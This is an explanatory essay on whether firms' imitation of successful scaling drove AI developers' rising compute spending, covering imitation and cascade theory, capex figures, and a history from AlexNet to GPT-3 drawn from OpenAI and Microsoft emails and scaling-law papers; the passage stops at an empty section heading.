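# Did imitation of successful scaling drive the race for computing power in AI?

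## The question and the evidence that could answer it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have raised their spending on computing power from thousands of dollars per model in the early 2010s to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, across a handful of companies, in 2026. A common explanation is that a larger model succeeded in public, competitors copied it, and each then tried to outspend the rest. This explanation combines two claims. One is that firms spent more on computing power because they watched each other. The other is that the success of large models pulled AI research as a whole towards ever larger models and away from other approaches. Either claim could be true without the other. Companies could have matched each other's budgets while researchers kept pursuing many methods, or cheaper chips could explain all of the spending even if researchers did crowd into one method.

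Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They count it in processors, usually GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel), or in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. It starts with more or less random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and changes them slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the model's errors. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute. Scaling means improving a model mainly by giving it more parameters, data and compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how the model's error falls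 as those quantities grow.

Capital expenditure (capex, spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. A wider forecast by the analysts TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, adds Oracle and four Chinese companies and totals $957 billion for 2026. Capex is a loose measure of the race to build better models, since the same data centres also run finished models for paying customers. A rise in capex can therefore reflect competition between laboratories, customer demand, or both.

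### Two reasons to copy

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based imitation, a firm follows another that it believes is better informed. In rivalry-based imitation, a firm follows a competitor to keep up with it or to limit the rivalry between them. A laboratory's imitation is information-based if it builds a large model because a rival's success convinced it that large models work. It is rivalry-based if the laboratory's managers doubt the result but fear losing customers and staff if the rival turns out to be right.

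The two motives should lead firms to behave differently when a success they copied turns out to be false. Suppose a celebrated model proves worthless because its high test scores came from test questions that had leaked into its training data. Firms that followed because they took the model's success as information no longer have a reason to continue and should stop. Firms that followed to keep level with their rivals still have a reason to continue until those rivals stop. Firms will often have both motives. Delios, Gaur and Makino (2008), in *The Timing of International Expansion*, treated the two theories as complementary when they studied how Japanese firms moved abroad between 1980 and 2002.

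*International experience and imitation of location choices* (Spadafora, Giachetti and colleagues, 2023) also quotes the conditions under which Lieberman and Asaba proposed that each motive should dominate. Information should matter most when firms differ in size, resources or market position, or when uncertainty is very high. Rivalry should matter most when uncertainty is low or when competitors are closely matched, because such firms tend to know the same things already. AI meets conditions for both motives, since nobody knows what the next tenfold increase in compute will achieve and the companies that can afford it closely resemble one another. Rivalry should at least have mattered more as the field narrowed to a few very large companies with similar resources.

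*Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999), an earlier study by the same two researchers, shows how to look for the difference. It examined the Japanese soft-drink industry, where companies quickly copied each other's products. A maker of edible oils introduced a honey drink in 1985. The large brewer and drinks company Suntory brought out its own in 1986, many others followed, and in 1989 alone 28 firms introduced one. Firms that copy to avoid having to find things out for themselves should follow larger competitors, whose choices look better informed, while firms that copy to protect a competitive position should follow firms like themselves. The study found both patterns, since firms entered brand-new categories after larger competitors had, and often matched companies with similar resources in established categories. The two researchers acknowledge that firms of the same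 background also share a way of seeing the market, which weakens the method because copying similar firms can then be a way of learning too.

Rivalry-based imitation can grow into an arms race. In a compute arms race, developers raise their spending on compute in response to each other's increases. If a small laboratory copies a large one and the large one doesn't respond, there is imitation but no race. There is also no race if ten firms double their budgets in the same year for reasons unrelated to each other's spending. Asaba and Lieberman cite Frederick Knickerbocker's 1973 argument for why cautious managers would match their rivals' moves. Writing about American companies investing abroad, he argued that if every firm makes the same move, none ends up worse placed than the others, even when the move is a poor one.

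An arms race is not wasteful by definition. Over-investment, meaning spending more than would be best for the firms as a group or for society, is a further claim, which economists examine with contest models. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) argues that AI firms have an incentive to overinvest just to stay ahead of competitors, and cites as an example Google's plan to spend $185 billion on AI capex in 2026, against a 2025 cash flow of $165 billion. These figures show a company at the limit of its means, but they don't establish its motive, because a firm that expected very large profits might borrow just as heavily even if it ignored its rivals.

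### How sensible firms can copy a mistake

Two papers from 1992 showed that information-based imitation, or learning from what others do, can go wrong even when everyone reasons correctly. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine people have private tips that B is better, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes there. The second person's tip for B cancels the first person's tip for A, so the second person follows general opinion and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice and is in the same position. All 100 end up in A, although their tips taken together point overwhelmingly to B.

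Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on that person's own evidence.

In an example with AI firms, several firms decide in turn whether to spend heavily on scaling. Before any tests, there is a 50% chance that scaling will be profitable. Each firm runs a private test that is right two-thirds of the time, and sees earlier firms' choices but not their test results.

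Firm 1 does what its test recommends, so firm 2 can infer firm 1's result from firm 1's choice. If firm 2's test agrees, firm 2 makes the same choice. If the tests disagree, they cancel out and the odds are even again. We assume that an undecided firm follows its own test. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two test results.

Suppose both firms invested. Each favourable result doubles the odds that scaling pays, so firm 3 starts from odds of 4 to 1 in favour before it looks at its own test. An unfavourable result would halve the odds to 2 to 1, a two-thirds probability that scaling pays, and firm 3 would still invest. A favourable result would raise them to 8 to 1, and firm 3 would invest then too. Because firm 3 invests either way, firm 4 learns nothing from its choice. Firm 4 therefore starts from the same 4 to 1 odds and also invests whatever its own test finds. Every later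 firm does the same, so no investment after the second adds evidence about whether scaling pays.

The cascade can be wrong. Suppose that scaling does not in fact pay. The chance that the first two tests both mislead is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the tests disagree, the choices cancel, and firm 3 begins afresh as if it were first. Each pair of firms therefore either starts a cascade or resets the process, and the share of cascades that are wrong is

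(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If *p* is the chance that a test is right, the general formula for the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − *p*)² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). This follows from the result for a correct cascade in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). In the 1992 version, undecided firms toss a coin, which makes the second firm's choice a poorer guide to its test and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7.

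A firm that follows the others has a one in five chance of being wrong, compared with one in three if it relies on its own test, so each follower does well to follow. But the group does worse than it could, because on average fewer than four firms act on their own evidence before a cascade begins, whereas a large number of firms that shared their test results would almost certainly find the right answer. A respected leader can make things worse. If the other firms know that the first firm's test is even slightly more reliable than theirs, the second firm defers to it at once, and every firm then acts on the result of a single test.

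Cascades are also fragile. In the example, one new public result against scaling, as reliable as a private test, cuts the odds in favour of scaling from 4:1 to 2:1. A firm whose own test is also unfavourable is then undecided, and goes back to following its own evidence. The 1992 paper contrasts this with conformity that arises because people punish deviants or because a choice pays better when others make it too. That kind of conformity becomes harder to break as more people join. Spending driven by rivalry should likewise survive bad news that would end a cascade.

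The model fits AI developers imperfectly, mainly because they see their rivals' results as well as their choices. Laboratories publish test scores and sell access to their systems, so a competitor can try a system before deciding whether to build one like it. A company that examined GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, before training its own had far more evidence than the third firm in the example. Following a rival in this way may be sound learning. It becomes herding only if the follower copies because others have done so and gives its own evidence too little weight.

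Real firms also differ from those in the example because they choose how much to invest, not only whether to invest. Bikhchandani and his co-authors explain in their 2021 survey that finely graded choices can reveal so much about each person's evidence that people who choose later eventually learn the truth. Real firms also choose again every year, after new experiments. The survey leaves out cases in which one person's payoff depends on what others choose, as it normally does for companies that compete for the same customers.

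Even when everyone can see the results, a group can still settle on the worse option. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example in which option *a* yields either 1 or −1, option *b* yields either 2 or −2, and everyone sees every payoff. Early users try *a* and get 1. If *b* looked unpromising at the start, nobody has a reason to risk it, and the group may stay with *a* for good even when *b* would have yielded 2. This applies more to the direction of research than to budgets. Each success of a larger model is real evidence about scaling, but little evidence about a method that no one has funded on a similar scale. Banerjee gave academics who choose a "hot" topic as an example of people influenced by what those around them do.

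### What else could make firms act alike

A common cause is a change that leads many firms to act alike without any of them copying another. Four candidates matter for AI:

- **Cheaper hardware.** When the price of a FLOP falls, every developer can afford a larger model. This accounts more easily for growth in compute than for growth in spending, because total spending rises only if buyers increase their purchases by more than the price has fallen.
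- **Independent discovery.** Researchers with similar training, tools and data may find separately that larger models work better.
- **Customer demand.** If people want to buy AI services, each supplier needs more chips to serve its own customers.
- **Firms' own experiments.** A company can fit a scaling law to its own small training runs and conclude that a large one is worth the money.

Imitation is sometimes hard to distinguish from independent discovery. Two firms may build identical models in the same month after reaching the conclusion that scaling works in different ways. If one learned it from a competitor's published paper and the other from its own research, only the first is imitating for information.

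The companies' spending plans for 2026 show why similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of imitation. Between January and July, according to Fitzgerald's table, Amazon raised its planned capex from $200 billion to $220 billion, Google from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta from $115–135 billion to $130–145 billion. Microsoft's figure went from an estimate of at least $140 billion to $175 billion. These increases could have come from four rivals matching one another or from four suppliers responding to a simultaneous rise in orders.

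Economists have faced this problem in other industries. *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017) studies more than 6,000 public companies between 1996 and 2011 and finds a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 between a firm's investment and that of its product-market peers. Firms that sell similar things face the same shocks and hear the same news, so the correlation alone does not show influence. To isolate influence, the paper uses changes in a competitor's investment with local causes. For example, a furniture maker in Austin might have a competitor in Boston. If Boston companies in unrelated trades, such as footwear, are investing more, local conditions have probably encouraged the Boston furniture maker to invest more too, for reasons the Austin firm cannot see directly. The test is whether the Austin firm responds to the part of its competitor's investment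 that those conditions explain.

Firms raised their own investment by about 10% in response to a one-standard-deviation rise in their peers' investment. The response was stronger in concentrated industries and among smaller firms with less precise information, which suggests that firms treat a competitor's investment as information about the market. The finding makes imitation in AI plausible, but the method can hardly be used to measure it there, because it requires thousands of firms and the race for compute has involved a few dozen at most.

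Researchers have also mistaken the effects of a common cause for imitation. Arthur Andersen's clients left the auditor in 2001 and 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had approved. One study found that clients were more likely to leave when others had left, and inferred that they were copying each other. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, point out that Andersen was collapsing and its clients had little choice but to leave. They instead studied which new auditor each client chose, because clients would tend to share an auditor with rivals they copied but not with rivals they avoided. They found no evidence of imitation, and some evidence that rivals avoided sharing an auditor.

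### Five tests

No single observation can separate imitation from common causes in AI, but five kinds of evidence can narrow the possibilities.

A company can have copied a leader's success only if it decided to invest after it could have known of that success. The date of the decision matters more than the date of the payment, because data centres take years to plan and build and suppliers run late. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected spending by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to delayed deliveries of outside capacity. On a chart, the cut would look like a loss of enthusiasm. The right order of events is also weak evidence by itself, because a rival's success can raise customer demand, and companies may be investing to meet it.

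Emails, memos and testimony can show why people wanted more compute. If someone argues in a memo that a rival has shown a method to work, that suggests the rival's results served as information, whereas an argument that the company must not come second, whatever the merits of the method, suggests rivalry. Private papers from before a decision deserve more trust than later public statements, because executives suit their reasons to their audience. They may stress customers when talking to shareholders, and a competitor when talking to a funder who fears it. Even a candid email gives only the writer's reasons, and the writer may not have set the budget.

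Shared arbitrary details and errors are evidence of copying. Laboratories working independently should agree on what is true, because they are studying the same thing, but they have much less reason to agree on an arbitrary setting or a mistake. If several adopt the same flawed rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text, they probably took it from one source. This evidence can establish copying more firmly than the other tests can. It also favours the information-based kind of copying, since a firm that only wants to match a rival's spending doesn't need to know its methods. But it doesn't show that firms copied each other's budgets, because two firms can use the same methods and have separate reasons for how much they spend.

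**Firms that did not follow.** *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares capital spending with revenue at large American companies and finds no jump at Apple comparable to those at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Apple could buy the same cheaper chips and read the same research, so those two causes cannot be enough on their own. Customer demand fits the comparison better, because Apple does not run a large business renting computers to other companies, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do. Meta's heavy spending is harder to explain by demand from cloud customers alone, because it has no such long-established business either.

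A gradual cause, such as a steady fall in the price of computation, should produce a fairly smooth spending curve. If a rival's success led other firms to spend more, their spending should grow faster after it than before, and the change should be largest among firms that had lagged behind or competed most directly with the leader. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* dates one such acceleration to 2023, when the four big spenders began to raise their capital expenditure sharply. A popular new product can speed up spending by increasing demand as well as by making rivals afraid of falling behind, so the best evidence comes from results that impressed other developers before they attracted many customers. If spending kept growing at its old rate after a famous result, imitation of that result cannot have added much to it.

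## 2012 to 2019: laboratories measure themselves against rivals' computing power

Histories of the race for computing power usually start with AlexNet, a program for recognising objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto in 2012. AlexNet was a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and it had 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted by hand into categories. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at what a picture showed. The Toronto entry, which averaged several such networks, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

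In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate had limited the size of their network, and that they expected better results simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Sutskever later became OpenAI's research director, so at least one person who pushed for more compute there had not acquired his belief in scale from a competitor.

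Other organisations reacted to AlexNet within weeks. The three researchers behind it set up a company with no products and put it up for auction in December 2012. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind bid by email until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. The bidders were imitating a success, but they were competing for people. Copying the model did not yet require a large compute budget, because the published paper and two graphics cards were enough.

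DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, trained AlphaGo to play the board game Go, partly on records of human games and partly by having it play against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. At full strength, the version that DeepMind had described in *Nature* that January ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs.

Competitors drew different lessons from DeepMind's progress. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI, wrote on 22 February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote this after the *Nature* paper and before the match, but his email doesn't mention Go. He wanted to pay more for researchers. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, wrote in January 2018 that AlphaGo had helped to validate self-play, in which a program learns by competing against copies of itself. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief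 technology officer, thought for years that game-playing programs were stunts.

### OpenAI counts its rivals' processors

OpenAI's founders were thinking about Google from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through a lawsuit.

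Compute was not yet the main concern. On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Sutskever replied that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He called massive clusters (large groups of linked processors) "very worth getting" but said they played "a less important role".

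In an update to Musk and Brockman on 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote that a cluster can run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and that 95% of progress came from the second use. Until recently, he explained, nobody could spread one experiment over many machines, so Google's extra hardware helped it little and a university laboratory could compete. Several research groups had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle in a similar time. He concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

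Much of this came from OpenAI's own experiments with Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for territory. Each experiment was already using more than 1,000 processor cores for a simplified game between two players, and Sutskever reported that performance rose as OpenAI added more cores. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He justified the June request by citing what OpenAI's projects required and didn't mention any competitor's budget.

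His email of 12 July relied much more on examples from other companies. He wrote that Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to search for a better image classifier design, a job that usually took up researchers' time. Facebook had shown how to train a large ImageNet model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Both results were published, so OpenAI could learn from them whether or not it feared the companies.

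Sutskever also estimated how much hardware his competitors had. He thought that Google Brain, the company's main AI group at the time, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He wrote that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He attributed Brain's impressive year to its having ten to a hundred times more GPUs than anyone else, although by his own figures it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. These were an outsider's guesses, but they matter for the imitation hypothesis because he used them to decide what OpenAI needed.

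He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. That would have given OpenAI about a twentieth of what he believed Google Brain had. But the same list of goals included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which he hoped to get through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up. This goal is the clearest sign of rivalry in the email, because a laboratory that only wanted to test whether larger models worked would not need its rivals to have worse hardware.

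The July email also supports explanations that don't involve copying. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four to five years. He argued from the previous five years of research that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only lacked modern hardware. Any well-informed laboratory could have reached that view, and as one of AlexNet's creators he had better reason than most to hold it.

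OpenAI's program beat one of the world's best players at the two-player game on 11 August 2017, and Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step. By the end of the month, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that. Still, they were not trying to spend as much as they could. Brockman wrote in his notes of 6 November, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that the company would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed up the work for the moment.

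Musk compared OpenAI with Google more starkly. On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent him a chart showing that Google had submitted far more papers to a leading conference than anyone else. Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders within the hour and told them that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Later that day, Karpathy wrote that progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He argued that Google could quickly copy any algorithm OpenAI published and run it on a scale that OpenAI had no way of matching. Musk left OpenAI's board in February. In December he put its chance of staying relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

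In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI said that the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field" had forced it to scale much faster than planned. This is close to how one side in an arms race behaves, scaling up because others do. But the statement was meant to justify a controversial change to the public, so it deserves less weight than the 2017 emails.

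The emails are also biased. OpenAI (2024) published many of them while defending itself against Musk's claim that it had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit. It chose which messages to publish and blacked out parts of them. Messages in which Musk and others agree that AI will cost billions help its defence, because they make a profit-seeking company look unavoidable. The dates and wording are still good evidence of what people argued at the time, but the selection may exaggerate how much they focused on compute and Google.

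The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the jury decided Musk had sued too late and so gave no verdict on the rest of the dispute. But the testimony added to the evidence that OpenAI had learned from its own experiments. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), Brockman said that the first Dota program had run on 16 processor cores, and that each week the team doubled the cores and the program became twice as good. He was speaking nine years later, as a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, but Sutskever's update from June 2017 describes the same pattern. Sutskever testified that progress in AI needs a big computer because the brain is a big computer, a reason unrelated to competitors.

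OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued instead that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report of his opening statement to the jury. Savitt was representing Musk's opponent, but Musk's emails make the claim plausible.

Together, the documents show that OpenAI wanted more compute both because its own experiments got better results with it and because Google had so much. They don't show an arms race, because nothing in them suggests that Google bought more in response to OpenAI. Everyone writing these emails was trying to catch up with Google, which by Sutskever's account already had its GPUs. The documents don't give Google's reasons for buying them.

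### Microsoft refuses, then invests

Microsoft saw OpenAI's Dota results early and at first declined to pay for more. In 2016 it had agreed to sell OpenAI $60 million of computing on Azure, its cloud service, for $10 million, hoping for publicity and new customers. Weeks after the win in August 2017, Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to support the five-player version, which would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. Emails in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* show that Jason Zander, a senior cloud executive, estimated the deal would lose Microsoft about $150 million and called it "a non-starter".

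The discussion went on until January 2018. Nadella conceded that OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or outside customers, as quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). Scott was "highly skeptical" of a breakthrough and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable GPUs. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, guessed that DeepMind's example might explain Altman's interest in beating human champions. The competitor the executives worried about was Amazon, which might win OpenAI's business and benefit from whatever OpenAI invented, but that fear did not change their decision. Google was the company OpenAI's founders most wanted to catch, yet OpenAI rented Google's cloud machines for the Dota work instead, as GeekWire found in court filings.

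This refusal is a problem for any simple version of the imitation hypothesis. Microsoft was rich, had the expertise to understand the result, and had heard about it from the people responsible. It refused because its executives thought a game-playing program would cost a great deal and contribute little to their products.

In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that later became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Scott explained why he had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had dismissed the efforts of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over games. "That was a mistake," he wrote. He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily reproduce.

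His main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft had the design of the larger version, which had 340 million parameters, but took about six months to train it because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott saw the effect in Microsoft's tracking of its competitors, where one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by ten percentage points. He became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between the companies.

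Scott's account mixes the two motives for imitation. Microsoft learned from its failed attempt to copy Google quickly that a published design was not enough and that the skill of training at scale took years to build. This is information-based imitation, and the information came from Microsoft's own experience as well as from Google's success. But Google's improvement also threatened Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which would have mattered to Microsoft even if BERT had no wider significance for AI. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

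Microsoft's board soon received a formal request for $1 billion. In a June 2019 memo, later an exhibit in the 2026 trial, Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results, according to GeekWire. He also made the commercial case that Microsoft needed a customer whose work would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft had to build. Google already had such work in-house. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected most of the profit to come from selling cloud services to OpenAI. Gates preferred to develop AI within the company. Nadella testified that he and Scott had favoured OpenAI because they found its work on language models more promising than the alternatives.

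Microsoft announced the investment in July 2019, the first of several that eventually totaled $13 billion. In *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Confino (2024) credited the June email with starting Microsoft's AI spending. The dates cast some doubt on this. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, and in March 2019 that he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars, though he didn't name the investor. Nadella replied to Scott that the email explained "why I want us to do this", so he evidently wanted the deal already. Scott's email is better evidence of why Microsoft made the decision than of how it began, though much of the text is blacked out, so it gives only some of the reasons.

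### A discovery that started no race

Baidu, the Chinese search company that had lost the auction for AlexNet's creators, produced stronger general evidence for scaling than any of these demonstrations. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell along a smooth curve as the training data grew, provided they used the best model size for each amount of data.

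The curve was a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. In its simplest form,

error = *a* × *D*^*b*,

where *D* is the amount of training data, *a* is a constant and *b* is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Baidu Research reported values of *b* between −0.35 and −0.07. At −0.35, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.35, or about 0.78, and a developer can halve the error with about seven times as much data. At −0.07, doubling the data removes only about 5% of the error, and halving it takes roughly 20,000 times as much data. Theorists had often predicted −0.5 or −1, which would have made progress much cheaper.

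Another surprise was that two different designs of language model in the study had the same value of *b*. The better design lowered the error at every dataset size but did not make it fall any faster as the data grew. This was a strong hint to favour larger training runs over clever designs.

*Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, a March 2018 blog review with the same title as the Baidu paper it discussed, suggested that the findings could affect some companies' strategies. However, no company is known to have raised its budget because of them. *Scaling laws literature review* traces the modern study of scaling laws to the Baidu paper and notes that such work only later became widely known and part of normal practice.

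One possible reason is that the results made progress predictable but, in language, also made it look extremely expensive. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu related error mainly to data, which was scarce in fields where people had to label each example by hand. They did not offer a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and data, which OpenAI researchers did in 2020. They also noted that many people already believed larger models and datasets improved accuracy, so readers could take the paper as a more exact statement of something they knew.

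Baidu's researchers also presented their work modestly, hoping that the curves would help people find faults in their models, set accuracy targets and plan computer systems. Baidu Research's own list of uses mentioned "the importance of continued computational scaling" last. In related work, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos studied how larger models affect training time, to help engineers design better hardware. Neither piece of work gave chief executives evidence that a competitor was about to overtake their company.

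The contrast with BERT supports the view that rivalry mattered. Hestness and colleagues gave every developer a reason to expect gains from scale, but no reason to fear falling behind. BERT gave developers both reasons, and Microsoft acted. However, this comparison covers only two cases, and they differ in other ways. BERT was a working model that companies could put into a search engine, while a curve fitted to small experiments left open whether a much larger model would be useful. A cautious company with no rivals might also have waited for a working model before acting.

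### How fast compute grew

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which gave the field a way to compare training runs by estimating the compute behind well-known AI results since AlexNet. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.5 months, which they later corrected to 3.4. These figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 3.4 months each. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before he joined OpenAI, so the interest in measuring scale may have reached OpenAI through him as well as through papers.

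Amodei and Hernandez attributed part of the growth to better chips, but they gave more weight to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. They reported that most results needed one to eight GPUs until 2014, and that large ones needed 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016. This matches what Sutskever had told Musk about the growing size of a competitive cluster. Cheaper hardware therefore cannot explain all of the growth, but the willingness to pay could have come from rivalry or from good results.

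Jaime Sevilla and colleagues later found much slower growth. Their paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), used figures for more than 100 notable models and estimated a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, compute would have grown roughly 1,300-fold over the same five years, instead of 300,000-fold. Amodei and Hernandez had found a steeper trend because they followed the most extreme results. Their chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program that used far more compute than almost any other system of its time.

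Sevilla and colleagues also saw a possible break in the trend in late 2015, when AlphaGo began a separate group of models that used 10 to 100 times more compute than others of the same period. Compute within this group then doubled only about every ten months, so if AlphaGo set off a rush to copy its scale, the rush did not make the largest models grow faster than the rest of the field. The sudden jump came from DeepMind, the company that others were supposedly imitating. A later estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that Sevilla directs, fits steady growth of four to five times a year to the whole period from 2010 to 2024. By that estimate, neither AlphaGo nor BERT visibly changed the growth rate, and any imitation they inspired helped to maintain the existing pace.

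## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how much a language model improves with more compute. In May, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its type. By September 2022, ten other companies and partnerships had trained models on a similar scale. The period is a good test of the imitation hypothesis because OpenAI described its success in detail and some of the researchers who followed have explained what they were doing.

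### What ten times more compute buys

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of text. Most were transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. They judged each model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

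The loss followed a power law, as the error had in Baidu's 2017 experiments, but this time the law related it directly to compute:

*L* = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula assumes the developer has enough text and divides the compute optimally between parameters and text.

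The predicted loss is 2.66 with 1 petaflop/s-day of compute and 2.37 with 10. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The smaller run produces a model that typically gives the right token a 7% chance, and the larger run raises that to a little over 9%, a modest gain for ten times the compute. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The law was valuable because it held across several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate the result of a large run from a series of smaller ones.

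Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a laboratory with ten times more compute train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text, a split that DeepMind revised in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. They found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. To copy the result, a laboratory therefore needed money, skilled engineers and confidence that the curve would continue, but not a secret design.

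That confidence was hard to justify from theory. Nobody knew why loss should follow a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would contradict each other, and so break down, at or before 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. They also did not know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. A research manager could therefore have accepted all their measurements and still declined to fund a much larger model.

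### The trend that GPT-3 joined

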